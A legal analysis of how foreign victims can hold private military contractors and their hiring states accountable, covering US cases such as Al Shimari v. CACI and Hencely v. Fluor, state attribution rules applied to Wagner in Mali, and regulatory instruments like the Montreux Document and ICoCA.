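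The foreign policy argument is weak for Abu Ghraib. Nobody in that case accused a foreign government, and Iraq had no functioning government of its own when the abuse took place. According to the March opinion, barring foreigners tortured by American soldiers from suing in the United States would do more damage abroad than letting them sue. Congress had passed the statute largely to avoid disputes with other countries over injuries to their citizens. But the argument about the powers of Congress applies whoever the defendant is, and it was enough to defeat the claims against CACI.

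*Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs tried to fit their case into what remained after *Cisco* by comparing CACI to pirates. They argued that it had sought profit, acted cruelly and without a state's authority, and done so where no foreign state was in control. The Fourth Circuit's March opinion had used the phrase "modern-day pirates", but the court now dismissed the claims in a few paragraphs. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, wrote separately that the plaintiffs had never brought a claim for piracy, that piracy means robbery at sea, and that on their theory any human rights violation would count. His objections are hard to answer after *Cisco*.

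The dismissal was "without prejudice", so in principle the three men can file a new suit on other grounds. Time limits will probably prevent this. Virginia, for example, allows only two years for most personal injury claims.

### The defences contractors use

*Cisco* is about whether a victim has a claim at all. Contractors also have defences, most of which derive from the immunity of the government that hired them.

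The United States cannot be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits over wrongs by federal employees but preserves the government's immunity for some kinds of claim. One exception covers decisions that involve discretion. Another, the combatant activities exception, covers claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. Neither exception mentions contractors, and the Act does not cover them. Suits against contractors are difficult for courts because they can in effect challenge the government's own decisions.

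In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's will, provided that the government had validly given it the authority. CACI claimed this protection, called derivative immunity, and failed, because it never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts of abuse. The Fourth Circuit held in March that a contractor cannot claim this immunity just because it was doing the general kind of work the government had hired it for.

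*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) added a defence based on preemption, the rule by which federal law or federal interests block a claim under state law. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards, so the company could not satisfy both the contract and the duty that the father said state law imposed. The court blocked such claims if three conditions are met:

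- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court also gave an example of a claim that could go ahead. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

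Lower courts then took preemption much further. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), other Iraqis sued CACI and Titan, which supplied interpreters, over abuse at Abu Ghraib. The D.C. Circuit blocked their state-law claims. It reasoned that the combatant activities exception is meant to keep tort law off the battlefield altogether, and that it therefore protects a contractor integrated into combat activities over which the military keeps command. It did not matter whether the military had ordered the abuse or forbidden it. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* did not protect contractors who broke federal policy. *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights, notes that another Abu Ghraib case settled in 2012. Abu Ghraib plaintiffs therefore got a dismissal, a settlement or a jury trial, depending partly on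 where they sued and which law they relied on.

Contractors also invoke the political question doctrine, which stops courts from reviewing decisions that the constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In the Fourth Circuit, it applies if the military directly controlled the contractor's conduct, or if the court would have to question sensitive military judgments. CACI argued both. But since the 2016 ruling the defence has not covered plainly unlawful conduct, and the jury had found torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

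CACI's last attempt of this kind concerned state secrets. The government had withheld the interrogators' names and records, so the interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms. The judges conceded that this put the company at a disadvantage, because jurors could not see the witnesses' faces. But they considered the trial fair because CACI could still argue that the abuse never happened and that the Army was in charge.

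### Hencely v. Fluor

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the rule from *Saleh*. The case arose from a suicide bombing on Veterans Day 2016 at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked in a vehicle yard there for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics for the base.

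Fluor hired Nayeb under a military policy called "Afghan First", which required contractors to employ as many Afghans as they could. The military had also vetted and approved him, though it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. But base rules required Fluor to keep workers like him in constant view whenever they left their work site. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing. Nayeb was heading towards a race on the base when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped him, and Nayeb set off his explosive vest. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. The Army's investigators put most of the blame on Fluor's poor supervision. They found that Nayeb had made the bomb on the base with tools that Fluor had let him check out, though he did not need them for his job.

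Hencely sued for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two Fluor subsidiaries are located. The Fourth Circuit ruled that federal law preempted his suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. It ruled this way even though it assumed that Fluor had violated its instructions and thought that a court could decide the case without assessing the military's decisions.

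The Supreme Court reversed this decision 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority that included all three liberal justices, first noted that no statute or constitutional provision expressly blocked the suit. *Boyle* did not help Fluor, because it protects contractors only when the government told them to do the very thing at issue. Nobody had told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so the case was more like the air conditioner than the helicopter hatch. The combatant activities exception protects the military's own decisions. Even if a similar federal interest could block suits against contractors, it would do so only if the contractor's conduct could reasonably count as the military's.

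Fluor and the government also argued that the constitution bars such suits because it gives war powers to Congress and the president alone. Thomas replied by citing old cases against military officers. In 1804 the court made a naval captain, George Little, pay damages for seizing a Danish ship, although he was following orders from the Secretary of the Navy. In 1852 it upheld a judgment against an American colonel who seized a merchant's goods in Mexico during a war. Since officers could be sued over their wartime actions, the majority saw no general constitutional rule that would protect a company.

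Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the majority had misjudged what a trial would involve. Fluor had said it would blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. A jury might therefore have to decide whether commanders had been wrong to accept the risks of "Afghan First", and officers might have to testify about base security. Alito thought state courts and state law should have no role in such matters. He would have blocked this suit because it interfered too much with the government's conduct of the war, but he did not defend the rule from *Saleh*.

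The decision only allows the suit to continue, so Fluor may still win. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the decision also overrides similar precedents in the D.C. and Third Circuits. If the three Iraqis had kept their state-law claims, preemption would no longer block those claims, but the political question doctrine still could.

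### Who is left to sue?

The table shows how these rules together affect someone who sues in an American court over harm suffered abroad in a war. It assumes that the person sues under ordinary tort law and within the time limit.

| | Suit against the US government | Suit against the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that the government ordered or authorised | Blocked by sovereign immunity | Blocked if the government had the power to give the order; uncertain if it did not |
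| Harm that the government neither ordered nor authorised | Blocked, because the government has not agreed to answer for contractors' wrongs | Usually open since *Hencely* |

The government is protected in both rows. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat, and the Alien Tort Statute does not waive the government's immunity, even for torture.

Whether a victim of ordered harm has anyone to sue depends on the order. Suppose the Army instructs a contractor's guards to fire at any car that crosses a painted line, and a guard kills a driver who had not seen it. If the Army had the power to give that instruction, the family cannot sue the government, and the contractor will say that it did what it was told. Suing the officer who wrote the rule would not help. Since 1988 a federal statute has turned most tort claims against government employees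 for acts in the course of their work into claims against the United States, which is immune here, so Captain Little would probably not have to pay today.

Sometimes this result is defensible, because the killing was a lawful act of war and nobody did wrong. But the Army may have been careless. For example, the line may have been invisible at night, and an officer may have ignored a warning about it. In that case there is an enforcement gap, because somebody is to blame but no court can award the family damages.

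The contractor's position is weaker if the order was illegal. Derivative immunity applies only if the government validly conferred the authority, and no official has the power to authorise torture. Under the Fourth Circuit's 2016 ruling, the political question doctrine does not protect plainly unlawful conduct either. A victim could therefore argue that an order to torture protects nobody. But *Hencely* concerned a company that had allegedly disobeyed its instructions, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide what happens when a company obeys instructions it should have refused.

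These rules give a contractor a strong reason to follow the government's instructions, since it may have to pay damages if it departs from them. They also give it a reason to get written approval for anything risky. That could improve supervision, or it could just move decisions to the government, which nobody can sue.

### Should contractors have these immunities?

One argument for contractor immunity is that lawsuits could interfere with military judgment. In *Hencely*, retired senior officers warned the Supreme Court that a contractor facing lawsuits would have to weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might say years later. This worry is serious when a contractor hesitates to follow an order, but much less so when the contractor ignores one, because the threat of a lawsuit then gives the contractor another reason to obey. Alito replied that the two situations are hard to separate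 at trial, since a contractor that disobeyed can still blame the military. He is probably right, but if this were enough to block a suit, a company could gain immunity by announcing a defence that embarrasses the government. The trial of CACI also suggests that courts can protect sensitive information without dismissing the case, though with some loss of fairness.

The military may share the blame for the Bagram bombing, but it is immune from suit. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if a jury thought the military partly responsible. That would be harsh on Fluor, but fairer than leaving Hencely without compensation from either of them, and Fluor would owe nothing unless it had been negligent itself.

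The argument from foreign affairs had the most influence on *Cisco*, and it is strongest when a suit requires an American judge to condemn another government. Suits against contractors working for the United States rarely require that. They may expose American misconduct, as courts-martial already do.

In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the prediction that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, so the government would end up paying for claims from which it was supposed to be immune. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within days of *Hencely* that companies were preparing to reconsider their pricing. CACI tried to recover its losses directly by bringing the United States into the lawsuit and asking it to cover any award. The trial judge rejected this because CACI had already settled its disputes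 with the government over the contract, and the appeals court said in March that the government was immune anyway.

Some costs will no doubt reach the taxpayer. But the harm occurs whether or not anyone can sue, and immunity leaves the injured person to bear the loss. Higher prices would also help careful companies if insurers charge them less than careless ones. Courts have long accepted that the government may pay more because its contractors obey ordinary law. During the Second World War, for instance, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy supplying an Army camp.

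Congress can grant immunity where it thinks the cost of liability is too high, as it did for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme. The Defense Department, however, warned its contractors in 2008 that they should not expect to use the government's immunity to escape liability for their own actions.

### What a foreign victim can still claim

Ordinary tort law now offers foreign victims the best chance. A guard's fatal shooting of a driver at a checkpoint could support claims for wrongful death and for negligent hiring or supervision. The reasoning in *Hencely* does not depend on the plaintiff being an American or a soldier. Federal courts can usually hear a dispute between a foreigner living abroad and an American company if more than $75,000 is at stake, and victims may also be able to sue in state court.

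The court may have to apply foreign law, however. South Carolina, like some other states, generally applies the law of the place where the injury happened. American judges have already applied Iraqi and Afghan law to claims against contractors. Alito doubted they could do this well. The Afghan civil code has 2,416 articles, but it covers liability for fault in one sentence and leaves out some important topics. Thomas answered that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law, and pointed out that the Defense Department had told contractors to study the law of the countries where they worked. A company sued over events in occupied Iraq might also claim immunity under Order 17.

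The Torture Victim Protection Act is of little use against a contractor working for the United States. It covers torture and unlawful killing only by people acting under the authority of a foreign state, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that it does not allow suits against companies. In *Cisco* the Court ruled that the Act does not allow suits against people who only helped a torturer either, and two of the three justices who dissented on the Alien Tort Statute agreed with that result. A person who orders torture can still be liable. So an Iraqi could perhaps use the Act against an American who ran a prison for another government, but not against one who did the same job for the Pentagon. Congress seems to have assumed in 1991 that victims of American officials could rely on the Alien Tort Statute. The March opinion in *Al Shimari* quotes a committee report saying that the Alien Tort Statute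 should "remain intact".

The narrowed Alien Tort Statute will seldom cover a contractor's wrongs. It might apply if a guard shot a foreign diplomat, or a traveller to whom the United States had promised safe passage, but the plaintiff would still have to overcome the presumption that the statute does not cover conduct abroad. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* are instead arguing that the statute at least gives federal courts the power to hear their claims under state law. The law firm Debevoise expects foreign plaintiffs to turn to other federal laws that expressly allow private suits (*Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute*, 2026). One such law, on human trafficking, would help a labourer whom a contractor had forced to work, but not the family of someone its guards had shot.

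Congress could also undo *Hencely* with a statute restoring contractors' immunity for combatant activities, even when they have broken their contracts. The Congressional Research Service listed this option in August 2026.

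## When does a state answer for what a hired company did?

Immunity at home stops courts from hearing claims against the United States, but it does not settle whether the country has broken international law. A state is responsible when an act breaches one of its international obligations and counts as its own. A soldier's acts on duty count automatically, but a hired guard's acts count only if they meet the rules of attribution.

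The usual statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, adopted after decades of work. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat the main ones as customary law, and the Montreux Document, a later statement by governments about contractors, restates them for hired companies. The starting point is that a state does not answer for private conduct. Three articles can bring a contractor's conduct home to a state all the same:

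- Article 4 covers state organs, such as a ministry, the police or the army. It includes anyone who has that status under the state's own law.
- Article 5 covers people and companies that are not organs but that "the law of that State" empowers to exercise governmental authority. They must be acting in that capacity at the time.
- Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct".

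Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs and for Article 5 companies even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, but this rule does not cover people who fall only under Article 8. If a state gives such people lawful instructions and they carry them out unlawfully, the state is normally not responsible unless it had effective control of the operation.

### A guard, an interrogator and a combat unit

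Whether Article 5 covers a guard's work depends largely on the job. It probably does not cover watching a warehouse, even one that belongs to the army, because any business might hire someone to do that. Stopping cars at a checkpoint and detaining their drivers is police or military work. At Nisour Square, Blackwater's guards closed a public traffic circle, which looks like an exercise of public authority, though the United States could reply that it had hired them only to protect diplomats. The choice of article would matter there because the shift leader had ignored an order. The disobedience would not be a defence for the United States under Article 5, but it might be a good one under Article 8, since no official had told the convoy to go to the square or to shoot.

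An interrogator who questions an army's prisoners is doing governmental work by almost any definition. Freeman and Ghahremani (2025), in *Symposium on PMSCs*, note that the Commission illustrates Article 5 with a security firm that a state hires to run a prison. CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib would be a strong case for Article 5 if a contract is enough to "empower" a company. Article 8 is harder to use because the Fourth Circuit described a "command vacuum", which is nearly the opposite of control. But if an officer approved the use of dogs on a particular prisoner, that would be an instruction. The United States answers in any case for the military police who took part, because they were soldiers.

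If a state enrols a combat unit in its armed forces, Article 4 applies. Article 4 also applies to an autonomous system that a state's own military fields, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. If the state hires the unit under a lawful contract, Article 5 probably applies, since few activities are more governmental than fighting a war. But if the state hires the unit secretly, or in breach of its own law, the claimant may be unable to show that the law empowered the unit, and will then have to prove state control under Article 8. The rules are therefore easier to apply to a state that hires openly than to one that conceals the hiring.

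### How much control is enough?

In the 1980s the United States funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for all of their abuses. The contras' heavy dependence on the United States, and even its general control over them, were not enough to make it responsible for their killings. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred.

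The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal (ICTY) took a broader view in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only in a war between states, so the judges had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" was enough. The ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, says the state must do more than finance and equip a force. It must also help plan and supervise military operations, but it need not have ordered any particular action. An extract from the judgment, the IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, explains that members of an organised group follow its rules and obey its head, so a state that controls the group as a whole does not need to instruct them one by one.

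The ICJ declined to adopt this test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). The court still found no effective control, because the evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. It also found that the army had not been so completely dependent on Belgrade that it was a state organ in fact, if not in law.

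A paramilitary unit called the Scorpions came closer to meeting the test. Documents described it as a unit of Serbia's interior ministry, and a video showed paramilitaries murdering six prisoners near Srebrenica. But the judges were not satisfied that the unit was a Serbian organ in mid-1995. They added that when a state places a unit at another authority's disposal, what the unit does on that authority's behalf counts as the authority's act rather than the state's. They demanded "fully conclusive" evidence of attribution as well as of the killings.

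The ICJ's narrow test has a sensible basis, since a state that arms a group may be unable to prevent a particular massacre, and a finding that the state committed genocide is among the gravest a court can make. One objection is that the state chose to keep its distance. This objection is stronger for companies than for rebels like the contras, who had a cause of their own, because companies go to war for pay. The reasoning in *Tadić* also fits companies fairly well, since their employees take orders from managers the state can deal with. But the ICJ's test is the one that applies in disputes between states.

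*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026) argues that neither complete dependence nor effective control fits the way states use contractors today. It proposes reading Article 5 so that a state answers whenever it employs a company for functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. This would work well for combat units and interrogators, because the claimant would not need to reconstruct who gave which order. It would help less with guards, because governments disagree about which guarding work is exclusively theirs. The larger obstacle is that Article 5 requires the state's law to empower the company. A court might read that requirement loosely when a government has broken its own law to hire fighters, but the drafters meant Article 5 to be narrow.

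### Duties to prevent, investigate and punish

Bosnia lost on attribution but won part of its case, because the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had more influence over the killers than any other state. It could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica, and it did nothing. Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia had the means to try to stop the massacre and manifestly refrained from using them, not that it definitely could have succeeded. Serbia had also failed in its duty to punish, because it had not done what it could to find and arrest Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander.

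Bosnia received no money, however, because the judges could not be sufficiently certain that a Serbian effort would have averted the massacre. The only remedy they granted was a declaration that Serbia had broken the law. But in 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, partly because Uganda had similarly failed to restrain other armed groups in a district it occupied.

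Humanitarian law and human rights treaties impose similar duties concerning contractors. These duties can bind the state that hires a company, the state where it is based and the state where it operates. The standard is due diligence, which means that a state must make reasonable efforts but need not succeed. A government that hears of killings by a company's guards has to investigate, and try the suspects if the evidence supports it, even if no official had any part in the killings. The United States could not have ignored the Nisour Square killings on the grounds that Blackwater was a private company. How far these duties extend beyond a state's own territory varies by treaty and is often the main point of dispute.

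### Wagner in Mali and the Central African Republic

The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, shows how difficult it can be to attribute a company's acts to a state. It emerged in Ukraine in 2014 and later operated in Syria and several African countries. Russian law criminalizes such companies, and for nearly a decade the Russian government denied backing Wagner.

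That changed in June 2023, after Prigozhin began and then abandoned a march on Moscow. President Vladimir Putin announced that the state had "fully financed" Wagner, spending nearly $1 billion between May 2022 and May 2023. Just Security's *The Wagner Group in Court* points out that this period excludes the March 2022 massacre of 500 unarmed civilians in Mali, in which Wagner was implicated.

The massacre took place in Moura, a town in central Mali, during a five-day operation by Malian forces and Wagner fighters (Johari 2026, *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries*). Freeman and Ghahremani think it unlikely that Wagner's acts in Mali count as Russia's. No Russian law made the company a state organ, and it had a good deal of autonomy. Russia outlaws such companies, so it did not obviously empower Wagner. The funding indicates influence, but there is little evidence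 that Moscow directed operations in Mali. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible by acknowledging conduct and adopting it as its own, but Russia had not done so for Mali. Putin's statement was about paying Wagner, which does not amount to adopting its crimes.

Leaked records suggest that Wagner was closer to the Russian state than the Kremlin admitted. According to Just Security, analysts examined the files of just over 13,000 fighters and found that Russian authorities had issued more than 5,800 of them passports in false names. That makes it hard to believe that Wagner was ever an ordinary private business. But it would probably not satisfy the ICJ, because the passports do not show who planned the operation at Moura.

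Mali's responsibility is easier to establish. Its own soldiers took part, and it is responsible for their actions regardless of Wagner's status. Mali also reportedly paid Wagner $10 million a month. If Malian law allowed the contracts, Article 5 may cover Wagner's fighters too. Mali's responsibility under Article 8 could vary by operation, because Malian officers led some while Wagner led others or acted alone.

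In 2023, Wagner fighters in Diallassagou were allegedly preparing to execute about thirty men, against the instructions of Malian army leaders, until Mali's defence minister intervened. Freeman and Ghahremani treat this as a sign of effective control. It could also show a lack of control, since the fighters had ignored the army on the spot and only a minister could stop them. The incident is better evidence that Mali breached its duty to prevent, because if the minister could save these men, the government presumably had some means of preventing other killings.

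Mali's denials may also work against it. In mid-2023 its foreign minister told the UN that the army operated "completely autonomously" and that no foreign force took part in its field operations. If that were true, Mali alone would be responsible for everything that happened in those operations. In September 2026 Amnesty International reported that Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters had murdered and tortured civilians in joint operations, according to AFP's *Mali army, Russian paramilitaries committed 'war crimes'* (2026).

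In the Central African Republic, Wagner fighters arrived in 2018 as instructors for the army. UN experts reported in 2021 that these instructors had taken part in killings, torture and looting. Russia acknowledged sending instructors but said they were unarmed and did not fight. This acknowledgment gave claimants a more formal link to Moscow than they had in Mali, but only to the lawful part of the mission. Under Article 8, claimants would still need to show that Russia ordered or controlled the operations in which the abuses took place.

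### The change to Africa Corps

Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023. The Russian defence ministry then moved most of Wagner's forces into a new body, Africa Corps. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali. By some estimates, 75 to 80 per cent of Africa Corps' personnel had served in Wagner.

The legal position changed more than the personnel did. Africa Corps belongs to the defence ministry, and Russian military intelligence oversees it. Freeman and Ghahremani see a strong argument that it is an organ of the Russian state. Russia has not formally designated it as one, but a state cannot escape responsibility by withholding the designation. If a fighter shot a prisoner for Africa Corps in 2026, the killing would probably be an act of the Russian state, though the same killing for Wagner in 2022 may not have been.

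Russia could still try to shift responsibility to Mali. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's acts may count only as those of the receiving state. But the receiving state must have exclusive direction and control of the organ, which is hard to reconcile with continuing supervision by Russian intelligence. If Mali lacks exclusive control, both states can be independently responsible for the same killing.

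Russia could also be responsible even if the fighters' acts are not attributed to it. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law. If Mali committed the violations and Russia supplied the weapons, Russia could answer for its assistance. But the Commission's commentary sets a demanding condition that the helping state must have intended to facilitate the wrong.

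### Deniability and the evidence of control

One reason governments hire fighters outside the chain of command is to be able to deny responsibility. A government answers for whatever its soldiers do on duty and has to explain their deaths. If it uses a company instead, it can supply the money, aircraft and weapons and keep its orders off the record. A claimant must then prove that the government controlled the company, using documents that the two of them hold. In the Bosnian case, Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents, and the ICJ turned down Bosnia's requests for unedited copies.

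This arrangement is risky for the government. If the government really leaves decisions to the company, it may lose control of the company, as Russia did in June 2023. If it gives detailed orders, it creates records that may leak and witnesses who may talk. Governments also hire contractors for reasons other than deniability. The United States has mostly used them openly, to save troops and fill gaps in its own staff.

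To prove effective control, a claimant needs evidence about the particular operation, ideally orders, intercepted radio traffic or testimony showing who chose the target. It would also help to show that state officers were present and in command, or had called off other attacks. Payrolls, arms deliveries and training on military bases can support an argument for complete dependence, but in the Nicaraguan and Bosnian cases the court accepted much evidence of this kind and still did not find attribution. For Article 5, the contract and the law that authorised it matter most.

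A breach of the duty to prevent is usually easier to prove. The claimant can rely on warnings that reached the government and on evidence of the government's influence over the company. UN reports and press coverage may be enough to show that the government was warned.

### The cases so far

Most courts that have dealt with Wagner or its associates have tried individuals, without having to rule on whether Russia was responsible. The main war crimes case concerns Voislav Torden, also known as Yan Petrovsky, a commander of Rusich, a neo-Nazi paramilitary group linked to Wagner. Finnish border guards stopped him at Helsinki airport in July 2023. Finland's Supreme Court refused to extradite him to Ukraine because of prison conditions there, so Finnish prosecutors charged him over a 2014 ambush in eastern Ukraine that killed 22 Ukrainian soldiers.

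In March 2025 the Helsinki District Court convicted Voislav Torden of four war crimes and sentenced him to life in prison, but dismissed the main count (*Finland jails Russian for life over 2014 'war crimes' in Ukraine*). On 31 August 2026 an appeals court convicted him on three counts and reduced the sentence to twelve and a half years. It found that he had opened fire in an ambush his side carried out under a foreign flag. But it found too little evidence that he had shot at wounded soldiers, and held that he bore no command responsibility for that shooting (Meduza's *Finnish court reduces Russian neo-Nazi Voislav Torden's sentence* (2026)).

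*War Crimes Accountability in Finland's Prosecution of Russian Mercenary* (Rondeaux and MacLeod, 2026) argues that the ruling opens new ways to prosecute Russia's irregular forces. The ruling does show that a court can convict such a fighter without first settling who employed him. But further prosecutions depend on suspects leaving Russia, and Torden's co-founder, Alexey Milchakov, was still at large when Just Security reported on the case in late 2024. The command responsibility charge also failed, which suggests that superiors will remain hard to convict.

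Findings in such trials can help a later claim against a state. The ICJ gave great weight to facts that the Yugoslav tribunal had established. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says Rusich belongs to an army corps of Russia's Southern Military District. The SSU is not neutral, but if a court accepted this, the claimant could rely on Article 4 and would not have to prove that Russia controlled the ambush.

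The other criminal cases have had less to do with wartime killings. In 2024 Polish prosecutors put two Russians who had distributed Wagner propaganda on trial for espionage, and Norway charged a Wagner defector with assault. Britain was detaining at least seven alleged Wagner fighters and collaborators, and the best-known case there concerned an arson attack on a London warehouse.

The first known case against a state for hosting and contracting such a company began on 20 April 2026. TRIAL International, the Pan African Lawyers Union and the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) filed it against Mali at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, according to FIDH's *Landmark case filed before African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2026). The case covers the operation at Moura and a later one at Hombori, in which more than 500 civilians allegedly died in total, according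 to The Citizen's *African Court to examine Mali–mercenary abuse allegations*.

Africanews' *Civil groups file case against Mali over Wagner Group abuses* (2026) reports that the groups accuse Mali of being responsible for the abuses and of failing to investigate or punish those who committed them. The second accusation is safer because it could succeed even if the judges decided that Wagner's fighters had acted on their own. The case was still pending when Johari wrote about it in late July.

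In June 2025 Tuareg associations also filed a complaint asking the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to act against the armies of Mali and Burkina Faso and against Africa Corps, according to allAfrica's *Tuaregs in Mali and Burkina File ICC Complaint Against Armies, Russian Allies*. The prosecutor does not have to open a case in response. Although Russia is not a member of the court, the court can try Russians for crimes in Mali because Mali joined it. Mali announced in September 2025 that it was leaving, but withdrawal takes a year from formal notice and does not stop proceedings that have already begun.

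Russia itself is much harder to bring before a court. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for widespread abuses in eastern Ukraine, including those by separatists in territory Russia controlled. But Russia has not been bound by the European Convention since September 2022, so the court cannot hear claims about Africa Corps' actions. The African Court has no jurisdiction over Russia, and the ICJ can usually hear a case against it only if a treaty between the parties allows it. Mali would be the natural state to complain about killings of its citizens, but in July 2026 it joined Niger, Burkina Faso and Russia in a pledge to strengthen military cooperation, as The Moscow Times' *Russia and Sahel States Pledge Stronger Military Ties Amid Insurgent Attacks* (2026) reports.

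## Can contracts, codes and licences do what the courts have not?

Courts deal with a killing after it has happened, but governments and the security industry have also tried to control contractors beforehand, through treaties on mercenaries, limits on outsourcing, a voluntary code of conduct and national laws. These measures can stop a badly run company from getting work, which a criminal trial rarely does. But they seldom give a victim's family anything, and they are weakest when the client doesn't care how its guards behave.

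### The law on mercenaries

The treaties on mercenaries cover very few contractors. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977, treats people as mercenaries only if they meet all of these conditions:

- Somebody recruited them specially to fight in an armed conflict.
- They do in fact take a direct part in the hostilities.
- Their main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised them much more than it pays comparable soldiers.
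- They are neither nationals of a party to the conflict nor residents of territory that a party controls.
- They do not belong to the armed forces of a party.
- No other state has sent them on official duty as members of its armed forces.

The Blackwater guards at Nisour Square would have failed this test on several counts. The company had hired them to protect diplomats rather than to fight, and they were citizens of a country whose troops were fighting in Iraq. Wagner's Russian fighters in Mali come closer to meeting the definition, but the Protocol does not apply to civil wars like Mali's. Members of Africa Corps would probably not meet the definition in any war, because Russia sends them on official duty.

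Article 47 denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, so a state that captures them can prosecute them simply for having fought. It does not make being a mercenary a crime. Most contractors are civilians, who have no right to fight anyway, and an unlawful killing is a crime whoever commits it. Classifying a contractor as a mercenary therefore adds little to the legal grounds for prosecuting a killing.

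The UN's 1989 convention on mercenaries goes further. It forbids states to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, makes it an offence for anyone else to do so, and obliges states to prosecute or extradite suspects. It also covers people hired to overthrow a government in peacetime. But it keeps the conditions about motive and nationality, and it created no body to supervise its members. Only about three dozen states have joined. They include Mali, which joined long before it hired Wagner, but not the United States, Britain or Russia.

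### Work that only the government may do

The United States has instead tried to limit what work contractors do. Federal agencies may not outsource "inherently governmental" functions, which a 1998 statute defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Combat is one, but guarding is harder to classify. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office reserved security work for the government if it directly supports combat as part of a larger armed force, or if it takes place where the responsible official sees a significant potential for it to turn into combat. Otherwise, agencies could hire armed guards, who could use deadly force to defend themselves and the people or property named in their contract.

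In practice it is hard to separate defence from combat. Guards who escort convoys through hostile streets are there to defend them, though everyone involved may expect a firefight. The official who judges the risk may also need the guards because no soldiers are available. The rule binds the agency rather than the company. If an agency outsources work it should have kept, the usual remedy is to take the work back, which gives no redress to people the guards have already shot.

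Congress set a stricter rule for interrogation. In 2009, five years after the photographs from Abu Ghraib became public, it barred contractors from interrogating the Defense Department's detainees. Contractors could still work as interpreters, and the Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for short periods. The same rule in 2003 would have kept CACI's interrogators out of Abu Ghraib, unless the Secretary had waived it.

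### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

The Montreux Document gives governments advice on handling the work they do outsource. Seventeen states agreed on it in September 2008, after talks started by Switzerland and the ICRC. It restates existing law and adds more than seventy recommended practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and reserving the right to end the contract. The recommendations are not binding, and nobody enforces them. States that support the document can compare their experience in a forum that Switzerland and the ICRC founded in 2014. In 2025, seventeen years after the document was agreed, the forum's work included a list of the participating states' regulators, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA).

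Companies that sign the International Code of Conduct, from November 2010, promise to vet and train their guards, to report incidents and to let outsiders bring complaints. Their guards may shoot at people only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a grave crime that threatens life. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), based in Geneva, monitors whether its members comply. Governments, companies and civil society groups each have a third of the seats on its board.

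According to its annual report (ICoCA (2025)), ICoCA had 177 companies in October 2025. Only 85 were certified, the highest level, while 22 were transitional members and 70 were affiliates. By April 2026 it had 189 companies, and Belize and Panama had joined, raising the number of member governments from eight to ten, according to board minutes (ICoCA (2026)).

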